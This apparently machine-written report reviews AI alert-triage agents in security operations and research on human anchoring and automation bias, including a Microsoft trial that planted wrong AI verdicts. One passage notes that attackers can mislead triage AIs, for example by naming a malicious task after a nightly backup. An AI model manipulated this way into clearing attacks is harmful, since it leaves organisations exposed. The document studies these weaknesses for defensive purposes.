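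### Finding the attack but not the whole story

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built by their employer, Amazon Web Services, on 794 simulated cases in cloud systems. The agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks (2.9%) and wrongly flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases (26.6%). It had access to only one main source of logs, which records actions in the cloud account but not what programs do on individual machines.

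For comparison, the paper says experienced analysts typically detect 85% to 90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of harmless alerts, based on estimates from operational data. Analysts did not assess the same 794 cases as the agent, so the test does not show that the agent performs better than people.

SIR-Bench also measures how much an agent discovers beyond the alert itself. Security engineers listed the facts that a thorough investigation of each case should uncover, such as which files an intruder copied. Begimher and colleagues report that the agent found 41.9% of these facts in the real attacks, although their figures for the four types of attack average about 34%. The agent usually recognised the attack, but on either figure it missed more than half of these facts.

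False alarms would be a much bigger problem in a real queue than in these tests, where attacks were common. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, 10 of them real attacks, AIDA would raise about 117 false alarms and Amazon's agent about 2,660 if the measured error rates carried over. Precision would fall from 95% to about 8% for AIDA, and from 84% to less than half a percent for Amazon's agent.

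### Dividing the work among several agents

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) also splits triage among several agents. One classifies the alert, specialists gather evidence for particular kinds of alert, and another agent combines their findings. The system escalates the alert if any specialist recommends it.

On records of real investigations, CORTEX achieved an F1 score of 0.78 for recognising alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same search tools. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but the paper defines this rate unusually, so it is not comparable with the false-alarm figures above. CORTEX took about two and a half minutes per alert, 3.4 times as long as the single agent.

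Wei and colleagues, four of whom work for a security vendor, do not report recall separately, so it is unclear whether CORTEX misses fewer attacks. In both their tests and AIDA's, the clearest benefit of dividing the work is fewer false alarms.

### Why a second model may be a weak check

A SOC might ask a second model to review the first one's verdicts. An attack then slips through only if both models miss it:

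P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first has missed)

If two models each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second model instead misses 60% of the attacks that the first one missed, 6% get past both, because the second model catches only 40% of the first one's misses instead of 90%.

The five approaches tested with GPT-4.1 missed many of the same attack alerts. Of the 225, 26 were missed by all five, compared with about 9 expected from their individual miss rates if their misses had been unrelated. The approaches also differed in useful ways, since a SOC that escalated every alert flagged by any of them would have caught the other 199. But it would also have raised 143 false alarms.

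Models from different companies make similar mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, so using two of the best models together may provide a less independent check than a buyer expects. Taking a majority vote among models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

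Direct evidence from security is more encouraging about false alarms than the evidence from exam questions. Anand and colleagues found 350 false alarms that only one or two of their five models raised, and 19 that four or more raised, so a second model could remove many false alarms. The researchers did not measure how often the models missed the same attacks, because a miss usually leaves no explanation to compare.

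Attackers may also try to influence the AI's conclusions, and they could mislead a second model in the same way. A second model also cannot make up for missing evidence if it searches the same logs. If the gateway's records never reached the SIEM, neither model will find any record of the thief's login, and their agreement will make the benign verdict on alert 5 look better supported than it is.

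## Does the starting point matter when people investigate without AI?

Analysts who have never used AI also choose a starting point, form an early idea of what happened and sometimes hold on to it too long. A SOC that starts counting missed attacks only after it buys an AI product may therefore blame the product for mistakes its analysts were already making. Studies of people working without AI have measured how quickly they work, what they notice and what they conclude. The starting point may affect one of these without affecting the others, since a slow investigation can still reach the right verdict.

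### How quickly analysts work

Suppose an analyst without AI investigates alert 5 from the invented intrusion, the scheduled task on the payroll server. She could start with a full packet capture, which records everything that passed over the network, and look for what the thief sent. Or she could start with a list of which machines connected to the server and when. The list has far less detail, but she can read it in a minute.

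Chris Sanders, who trains security analysts, ran experiments on which data source analysts open first. He found that 72% began with full packet captures, and that the first choice was associated with the speed of the investigation. This doesn't establish that the choice itself affected speed, because less experienced analysts may prefer packet captures and also work more slowly whatever they open. A researcher would have to assign the first source at random to rule this out. A faster investigation also doesn't necessarily reach the right verdict.

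Kersten and colleagues watched analysts at a commercial SOC more closely. Five interns, each with about three months' experience, thought aloud as they investigated 80 alerts each. Two interns saw each alert, so there were 400 investigations of 200 different alerts. The SOC's rules required analysts to escalate 22 of the 200, all from ten attacks that the researchers had replayed into its sensors. The other 178 came from the SOC's ordinary work.

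Two of the interns often followed the recommended order, from the relevance of the alert to evidence of an attack, while others jumped back and forth between steps. One opened a log, checked an address in it, realised it was the wrong log and looked for another, and did this eight times. The median investigation took eight actions for an attack alert and four for any other alert.

About a year later, the researchers gave four new interns a support system inside the SIEM. It had a tab for each of the four kinds of information, filled in simple facts automatically and ran prepared searches when the analyst clicked. Analysts could tick off what they had covered, but the system did not suggest a verdict. The interns carried out 36 investigations of 18 alerts from the first study, 10 of which were attack alerts. They took a median of 5.5 actions to investigate attack alerts, compared with eight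 before. For the other alerts, the researchers found no evidence of a reduction.

Kersten and colleagues interpret fewer actions as faster work, but they counted the actions analysts mentioned aloud rather than measuring time. The system also collected some of the information itself, so analysts would have needed fewer actions even if they reasoned exactly as before. It may even have slowed them down on easy alerts. One intern investigating a suspected data theft established that no connection to the suspicious address had succeeded, which was enough to dismiss the alert, but kept checking the address and learned nothing useful.

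### What people notice

In the first study, the interns nearly always looked at how the machine inside the organisation was behaving, but they considered each of the other three kinds of information in only about half of their investigations. They often relied on memory instead. "We have another SSH brute force, which happens quite often," one said of an alert about password guessing. Interns often remarked that an alert was common, but they searched the SIEM only once to check how often it had occurred.

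An analyst who recognises an alert in this way already has a starting point, without help from software. One intern began investigating a scan alert by checking whether the target machine had replied, hoping for a failed connection that would justify closing it. This shortcut is often sensible, because a failed connection usually means a failed attack. It is riskier when the analyst looks only for signs of a harmless explanation. If she expects alert 5 to be a routine backup and checks only that the backup account often schedules tasks, she will close the alert.

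The interns with the support system considered more kinds of information:

| Information considered | Attack alerts, without system | Attack alerts, with system | Other alerts, without system | Other alerts, with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the alert | 80% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Related or earlier alerts | 50% | 100% | 48% | 75% |
| Behaviour of the internal machine | 98% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
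| Evidence of an attack | 89% | 100% | 54% | 69% |
| Number of investigations | 44 | 20 | 356 | 16 |

Kersten and colleagues claim an improvement only for the first two rows. Those differences are large, but they come from comparing five interns with four others a year later, and the researchers did not assign anyone at random. One unusually careful intern would affect nine of the 36 investigations. The percentages without the system cover all 200 alerts, whereas those with it cover only 18, so some of the difference may come from the alerts rather than the system. Kersten and colleagues also do not report whether the second group's verdicts were more accurate.

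Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror directly tested whether an early impression changes what people find. They gave 53 digital forensic examiners, who search computers for evidence, the same file from a work computer and the same scenario, a leak of confidential information. The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court is prone to 'bias and error'* reports that most of the examiners worked in Norway, and that they had four to five hours to analyse 3 GB of data and write a report. According to Criminal Legal News, they worked alone and could not consult colleagues.

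Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* describes what each group learned about the case:

- *Strong guilt:* the suspect had confessed.
- *Weak guilt:* the suspect had sided with the workers in a dispute over wages.
- *Innocence:* the information suggested that the suspect had not done it.
- *Control:* the examiners received only the scenario.

Sunde and Dror then counted how many of 11 chosen traces each examiner found. The traces included emails, documents and chats, and none was complex. No examiner found all 11. About two thirds found between five and eight, and a quarter found four or fewer.

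The innocence group found the fewest traces, although its file contained the same evidence as the other groups' files. The weak-guilt group found significantly more. Examiners who had heard of a confession found about as many as the control group, so stronger information did not always have a stronger effect. Perhaps a confession makes further searching seem less necessary, whereas a vague suspicion encourages it.

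Examiners with the same case information also differed greatly from one another. Sunde and Dror measured agreement within each group using a coefficient where 0.80 or more is strong and below 0.667 is inadequate. The highest values for what examiners observed were 0.51 in the strong-guilt group and 0.44 in the innocence group. The case information therefore explains only part of why examiners found different things. Groups averaged about 13 people, so a few very thorough examiners could also noticeably change a group's result.

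These differences between people matter for any test of AI in a SOC. If one analyst investigates with an AI explanation and another without, much of the difference in what they find may have nothing to do with the AI. The forensic experiment also differs from triage. A SOC analyst often has minutes rather than hours, and an AI's explanation is at least about the alert, while a wage dispute is no evidence of what is on a computer. But a label such as "routine backup task" resembles the innocence information in that it gives the analyst a reason to expect to find little.

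### What people conclude

People can also judge the same evidence differently after hearing something new about the case. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. Researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements.

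Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, studied a problem with more evidence. They asked 24 employees of a research company, half of them with experience in intelligence analysis, to explain an explosion in a gun turret of the US battleship *Iowa* in 1989. Nobody has conclusively established the cause. The participants considered three explanations that the US Navy had proposed:

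- *Overram:* a crew member pushed the bags of gunpowder into the gun too fast or too far.
- *Friction:* static electricity built up during loading and caused a spark.
- *Sabotage:* a crew member hid a device among the powder bags.

The participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds of 15. The first two rounds favoured two of the three explanations, overram and sabotage, and contained no evidence against any of the three. The last two contained more evidence against overram and sabotage than against the third explanation, friction. Friction ended up the most likely by the researchers' scoring.

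After each round, the participants divided 100 points among the explanations according to how likely they thought each was. Twelve of them worked without any special method. Their average points were:

| After round | Overram | Friction | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 44.3 | 28.9 | 26.8 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 37.2 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 42.8 | 28.5 | 28.7 |

Friction took the lead after round 3, but overram was ahead again at the end. This looks like anchoring on the early evidence, though Cheikes and colleagues call the support for it weak. The participants did not always agree with the researchers about how strong each piece of evidence was, so they may have been following the evidence as they saw it. They also varied widely. Among all 24 participants, one lowered friction from 72 points to 30, and another raised it from 20 to 60.

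Another limit of the experiment is that everyone received the evidence in the same order. To show that the order mattered, the researchers would have needed a second group that read the later rounds first. If both groups had favoured overram, the evidence itself would have been the reason.

Cheikes and colleagues set out to repeat a 1989 experiment in which Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner tested anchoring with balanced evidence. Pairs of US Army intelligence analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would take, then received three rounds of reports. Each round contained three reports favouring each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral ones, so the analysts had no reason to become more certain of either. Yet their confidence tended to rise, whichever route they had chosen at first.

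Cheikes and colleagues found clearer evidence of confirmation bias. They asked participants to rate how strongly each piece of evidence supported or contradicted each explanation, from −2 to +2. People who were more confident in an explanation tended to rate later evidence as more favourable to it, with an overall correlation of 0.31. Where the researchers had judged that a piece of evidence supported or contradicted an explanation, only 14 of 984 ratings went in the opposite direction. The bias mainly affected how strongly people rated the evidence, for example when someone gave a favourable item +2 instead of +1.

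A correlation does not prove that a participant's first judgement influenced the later one. Someone who already knew that crews make loading errors might give overram many points and also find later evidence for it convincing. If the bias is real, however, showing an analyst contrary evidence may not be enough. She may agree that the 400 opened files do not fit the title "compromised mailbox" and still treat them as a minor detail.

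The other 12 participants used a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which they scored each piece of evidence against all three explanations as they read it. The method did not significantly reduce anchoring. Among people without intelligence experience, the correlation between confidence and later ratings was 0.19 with it and 0.77 without it, but these groups had only seven and five members. Experienced analysts showed no such benefit.

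There is less evidence about the verdicts of SOC analysts. Kersten and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment with ten junior analysts, in which the odds of classifying an alert correctly were 167% higher when analysts followed the recommended order of investigation. At that rate, an analyst who would otherwise be right 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) would be right 80% of the time (4 to 1).

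### The 3CX alerts of March 2023

3CX's office telephone program has more than 600,000 customers, according to *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023). In March 2023, customers were installing a version that contained malicious code. The security company SentinelOne (2023) reports that its software detected a sudden increase in suspicious behaviour by the program from 22 March. That day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether others were seeing alerts about the program. Goodin reports that 3CX's support team knew about the alerts but took no action for a week. On 29 March, another security company, CrowdStrike, observed the program contacting the attackers' servers and, in a few cases, attackers operating victims' machines directly.

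3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told the news site The Register that his team had not ignored the alerts, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). The team had checked the program on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus scanners. The scanners found nothing, so the team took the alert for a false positive, which Galea said was not unusual for internet telephone programs. The team repeated the check a few days later and got the same result.

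The team's expectation may have been right about most earlier alerts of this kind. But SentinelOne's software had reacted to what the program did. A VirusTotal scan mainly shows whether antivirus products recognise a file as malicious, and they may not recognise new malicious code inside a genuine program. Suppose the team had put the chance of an attack at 10%, and the scanners had a 20% chance of recognising one. By the formula for an empty search, a clean result should have lowered that estimate only to about 8%. Running the same scanners again adds little unless their makers have since learned something new.

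It is hard to say how much of this was anchoring. Galea was explaining his own company's mistake, and a team with no prior expectation might have trusted VirusTotal too. The case also cannot show how often analysts wrongly dismiss such alerts. It became famous because the alerts turned out to be right, and similar alerts that really are false seldom make the news.

Fortinet, another security company, reports that many of 3CX's customers made the same mistake. They took the detections for false positives and set exceptions, which tell security software to ignore a program. SentinelOne says its software had been blocking the infected installers, so a customer who set an exception for the program could have switched off a working defence.

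## Why do people stay close to a machine's suggestion?

An analyst may read every log and still make a judgement too close to the AI's score, or she may accept the score and never open the logs. Research on anchoring mainly addresses the first problem, and research on automation in cockpits and control rooms mainly addresses the second. Nearly all the experiments in both fields come from outside cyber security.

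### Anchoring on a number

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to produce a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and asked the participant to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received 10, and 45 in the group that received 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

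The two starting numbers were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, so about 36% of the difference carried over. The same measure works for a single judgement:

final estimate = *w* × starting value + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

In the 02:40 sign-in example, the AI gave a score of 20, the analyst would have reached 80 on her own, and she settled on 45, so her *w* is 58%.

For the wheel of fortune, the right *w* is zero, because the number has nothing to do with Africa. An AI's score is usually evidence, so it should get some weight. If the AI and the analyst were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, a *w* of 50% would give the best estimates on average. The analyst's 58% is therefore close to a sensible policy, although it misled her this time. To find out whether she anchors on the AI, a researcher would need many cases and a measure of how accurate she and the AI each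 are alone.

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation is that people start from the given value, move away from it and stop too soon. They found the same pattern when people produced the starting value themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there.

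Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed another explanation, in which the starting value changes what people think of. To decide whether a quantity is above or below a number, people first consider whether it might be about that number, and they recall facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind more easily when people make their estimate. In one experiment, the researchers asked whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below either 20°C or 5°C. Afterwards, people who had considered 20°C recognised summer words faster, and those who had considered 5°C recognised winter words faster.

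Both explanations may be right in different situations. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found signs of gradual adjustment mainly when people chose a starting value that they knew to be wrong. An analyst doesn't choose the AI's score or know whether it is wrong, which fits the recall explanation better. More time may not help her much, because the longer she thinks about "employee travelling", the more reasons for travel she may remember. Deliberately looking for reasons against the suggestion is more promising. When Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car, those who had first considered why a suggested price might be wrong gave valuations further from it.

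These experiments used numbers, and participants had little evidence to consult. The recall account extends fairly naturally to a written explanation, such as the title "compromised mailbox", but this is an inference.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong instruction (a commission error) or overlook a problem that the machine did not flag (an omission error). These errors do not correspond to false alarms and misses, because a commission error can also cause a miss. For example, an analyst may close an alert about a real attack because the AI suggested it.

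Skitka's *Automation* reports an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map and watched four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

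The eight trials included 100 events. The aid did not flag six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) among students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

The aid still improved the overall score. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. It raised correct responses by about 13 percentage points on the 88 events it handled correctly, and lowered them by about 52 points on the other twelve. At those rates, the aid would have lowered the total score if it had failed on more than about 20% of events, assuming students kept using it in the same way. But the total counts every event equally, and one overlooked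 attack can harm a company far more than several slow responses to harmless alerts.

On average, the students guessed that the aid was right 82% of the time. It was actually right about 94% of the time when it gave an instruction, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. A SOC manager who asks analysts how much they trust the AI may therefore learn little about how often they check it.

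Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator of a modern cockpit. On average, the pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that affected the flight, such as an altitude change that the system had not carried out. When a false message reported an engine fire, pilots shut down the engine although its other instruments looked normal. About two thirds later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. If analysts' memories work similarly, their notes on why they accepted an AI verdict may overstate how much they checked.

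Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

### Limited attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and argued that complacency and automation bias have a common cause in how people divide their attention. Their account can be applied to an analyst as follows:

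1. She has several things to do, and checking the AI takes time from the others.
2. The AI is nearly always right, so her checks seldom find anything.
3. She checks less, and nothing bad visibly happens, which encourages her to check less still.
4. When the AI makes a mistake, she does not look at the evidence against it, or looks without taking it in.

The third step is especially likely with alerts the AI has cleared. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, only one of the 9,891 cleared alerts was an attack. An analyst who checked 20 cleared alerts a shift would find a missed attack about once every 495 shifts, or roughly two working years.

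In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how competing work affects people's supervision of automation. Volunteers in a flight simulation steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated system that monitored the engines. They caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. This problem disappeared when supervising the system was their only task.

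This helps explain why expertice gave limited protection in the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. An expert understands a contradictory reading better than a novice does, but that helps only if she looks at it. Her experience may also have taught her that the machine is usually right. Instructions to verify every suggestion have a similar weakness, because people still have their other tasks to do. The students in the flying task knew that the aid could be wrong and the gauges could not, yet they followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

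Seeing an automated aid fail seems to encourage people to check it more than hearing that it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system with an automated diagnostic aid. Students who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, but some in both groups still followed a wrong diagnosis.

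Some commission errors persist even when people check more. In later simulator experiments, some people followed a wrong diagnosis after opening the readings that contradicted it. Some had discounted those readings, and others seemed to have looked at them without noticing the contradiction. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias broadly enough to cover all these cases, but the remedies differ. Putting the mailbox log on the analyst's first screen helps if she would otherwise not have opened it, but it helps less if she reads the new forwarding rule and thinks of a harmless reason for it.

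Some neglect is also reasonable. If a machine makes very few mistakes and checking is slow, an analyst should rarely check it. Missing an attack because she was busy elsewhere does not prove that she divided her time badly.

### An early suggestion in flight planning

The closest older parallel to an investigation that software has already framed comes from airline pilots. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 pilots four simulated flights with storms in the way and asked what the aircraft should do. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program:

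- *Sketching:* the pilot drew possible routes on a map, and the program calculated fuel and arrival times.
- *On request:* the pilot could also ask the program for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain.
- *Automatic:* the program displayed a suggested route at the start, and the pilot could use all the other tools as well.

The pilots had the same weather data in all three versions, and they thought aloud as they worked.

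On the first flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Of the 20 who could get suggestions, 18 took the program's route, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten who sketched chose that route, and six of the other eight kept further from the storm. Four of the ten who sketched also worked out a southern route, which none of the other 20 did.

Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for this difference. A pilot who sketched a route had to choose each leg, so he zoomed in on the point where the next leg might pass near the storm. When he saw how close it was, he considered that the forecast might be wrong. Most pilots with a finished route looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. They had the same data, but nothing in their task led them to look closely at that point. The researchers had not predicted this result,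 because they too had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast.

All the routes chosen on that flight were acceptable. On the second flight, the program's suggestion was clearly useful. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south of the storm into headwinds, a route that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the ten had never looked at the winds. Of the other 20 pilots, 19 went north.

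Layton and colleagues designed the third flight so that the program would make a bad suggestion. It treated the forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow together. The pilots' choices were:

| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
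| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Pilots in the automatic group explored the most, so they had not accepted the suggestion blindly. Several worked out a western route, saw moderate turbulence on its last third and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the program's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

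The difference in the pilots' final choices is weaker evidence than their reasoning. If the version made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as one pilot in ten versus four in ten about 30% of the time. Pilots also made serious mistakes without suggestions. One who sketched reached the same eastern route by choosing one leg at a time, and another flew all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than necessary. On the fourth flight, seven pilots in the automatic group took the suggested route, compared with five in each of the other groups, which is not a clear difference.

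An analyst could make the same mistake with the invented intrusion. She reads "compromised mailbox", wonders whether the thief was after the company's files, and checks the file server for malicious software. She finds none, so she drops the idea and returns to the title. But the thief didn't need malicious software to open 400 files, so her check was a poor test of that idea, and she never tested the title. If she had built the timeline herself, she would have had to decide what to look at after alert 3, just as the pilots who sketched had to choose their next leg.

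On the first flight, the on-request group accepted the program's route as often as the automatic group did, so asking for a suggestion did not prevent the effect. An assistant that waits for the analyst's question may therefore also narrow her search, especially if she asks before looking at the evidence. Later experiments have tested the timing of advice specifically.

### From organising information to proposing decisions

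Automation can gather information, analyse it, propose a decision or carry one out. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments to find out what happens as a machine takes over more of this work. In general, more automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked properly. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse and understood the situation less well.

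The harm was most likely to appear when a machine went from helping people analyse information to proposing what to do. A plausible reason is that people can simply agree with a proposed action, but if they receive only an analysis, they have to understand it well enough to choose an action themselves.

By this division, grouping and scoring alerts are forms of analysis, while "reset the password" is a proposed decision. An AI verdict such as "benign" falls between the two, because it describes what happened but, in triage, almost dictates closing the alert. A product that shows a verdict without a recommended action may therefore have much the same effect as one that shows both.

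Eighteen experiments are not many, and they used different tasks and measures. The boundary is a general pattern, so a SOC cannot use it to estimate how many attacks a particular feature would cause its analysts to miss.

### Wrong suggestions in medical imaging

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

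| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Expertise helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists still gave the right rating only 46% of the time. That figure is uncertain because there were only five of them. Dratsch and colleagues did not measure how well the same radiologists would have rated the images without any suggestion, so some of the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may reflect difficult images. Neighbouring categories on the rating scale are also easier to confuse than an attack and a harmless backup.

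A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with a language model. All 44 physicians had completed training in the use of AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations. For one group, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That group averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group given error-free recommendations. The training evidently did not prevent the errors from lowering scores, though the trial had no untrained group to show whether it reduced their effect.

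Emely Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller effect among 28 pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The pathologists abandoned an initially correct assessment after wrong AI advice in 7% of cases, and the AI improved their performance overall. The rate may be low partly because they made their own estimates before seeing the advice. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

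### Ignoring good advice

People also reject correct suggestions from machines. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions for the chest X-rays they were reading. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet on average its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image.

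This result conflicts less with the mammography study than it may seem to. An analyst who cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones can follow wrong ones and reject right ones in the same shift. A general warning to trust the AI less would then prevent some errors and cause others.

Frequent false alarms make people more likely to ignore real ones. In experiments by James Bliss and colleagues, people had to decide whether to interrupt another task to respond to alarms. Most of them roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, so if 25% were real, they responded to about a quarter. People who do this will miss real alarms unless they can tell which ones are real.

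In the earlier example, nine of the 109 alerts the tool flagged (8%) were real attacks. An analyst who responded to a random 8% of the alerts would open about nine and probably find one attack or none. Analysts do not choose at random, and a quick look at each alert may improve their choice considerably. But the calculation helps explain why a SOC with a sensitive detector may catch fewer attacks than one with a less sensitive but more precise detector.

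False alarms do not always have this effect. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied records from five American air traffic control centres, where nearly half of the warnings about aircraft coming too close were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore real ones. They could often see the conflict on their own screens before the warning came. SOC analysts rarely have such an independent view, because without an alert they usually don't know that anything has happened.

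Analysts' trust in a machine's warnings can also differ from their trust in its silence. An analyst who has opened many false alarms may stop taking flagged alerts seriously. But she seldom opens the alerts the AI marks as benign, so she has no comparable experience of its errors there and may go on accepting those verdicts. However, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that in a simulated task, false alarms also made people rely less on the machine when it was silent.

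### Which conditions match a SOC

The experiments resemble a SOC in several ways. An analyst has other work competing for her attention, the machine's suggestion often comes before the evidence, and accepting it takes less effort than checking it. The differences may strengthen or weaken the effect:

| Condition | In the experiments | In a SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 12 of 100 events for Skitka's students, 12 of the last 40 mammograms | Vary by product, and missed attacks are very rare among cleared alerts |
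| Evidence for checking | Skitka's gauges were always accurate | Logs may be missing or incomplete |
| Time spent with the machine | Usually a single session | Months or years |
| Feedback | Researchers knew the right answer in most studies | Analysts may never learn that they closed a real attack |
| Form of the suggestion | Mostly a prompt, a rating or a route | Often a written explanation with cited records |

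SOC analysts probably check less than the participants did, because the tool's errors are rare and analysts use it for a long time. Incomplete logs also make their checks less useful. A written explanation could help or hinder checking, since the records in it give analysts something to verify, but its account of events may also guide them towards facts that fit it.

The participants also differ from analysts. Students in a laboratory have less at stake than analysts and less knowledge with which to question a wrong instruction. The pilots and radiologists were experts at their tasks, whereas a first-tier analyst often has only a few months' experience. But an unsure analyst can usually pass an alert to a senior colleague, an option that most of the experiments did not offer.

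None of the experiments included an opponent. Unlike the storms in the planning experiment, an attacker can study a security product and choose methods that it tends to clear. If an attacker names a scheduled task after the company's nightly backup, the AI may label it benign, and the name also gives the analyst a reason to agree.

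## What happened when analysts were given AI verdicts in a randomised trial?

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft experiment on how AI verdicts affect security analysts. The 167 participants judged suspicious emails with or without help from the company's Phishing Triage Agent, which Microsoft says uses a language model to assess emails reported by users. With the agent's verdicts, analysts cleared many more harmless emails. But when the agent wrongly labelled a malicious email benign, they missed it almost three times as often as analysts working without AI.

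### How the trial worked

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Bono, who works for Microsoft, took a random sample of 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Expert graders and security researchers judged 82 of them harmless and 11 malicious.

Each analyst received 25 emails, one at a time. For each email, they could open a folder with a screenshot, the full text, a list of links, pictures of what the links led to and safe copies of any attachments. They then had to answer "malicious" or "not malicious", and could not answer "uncertain" or go back to change an answer.

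Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- *Control* (52 analysts): the emails came in random order, with no mention of AI.
- *Order only* (59 analysts): the emails that the agent had flagged came first, but the analysts did not know this and saw no verdicts.
- *Verdict* (56 analysts): the emails came in the same order as in the order-only group, and the agent's verdict appeared above the question. A text file in the folder gave the agent's reasons.

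The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono added mistakes for analysts to catch. For each wrong benign verdict, he changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to benign and replaced its explanation with one written for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the explanation for a genuine one. He made ten wrong benign verdicts and five wrong malicious ones, and checked that none of the explanations obviously contradicted the email.

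Every analyst's 25 emails had the same make-up:

| | Flagged by the agent | Cleared by the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails | 4 | 1 (planted error) | 5 |
| Harmless emails | 1 (planted error) | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The agent's malicious verdicts were therefore right 80% of the time and its benign verdicts 95% of the time. Bono told the verdict group both figures, so they knew how far they could trust the agent.

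Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, because a missed attack is usually worse than a false alarm. Bono then ranked them by multiplying their percentile for points by their percentile for speed. The top tenth received $85, the next tenth $70 and the next $55. Everyone else who had worked in good faith received $35.

### Where the gains came from

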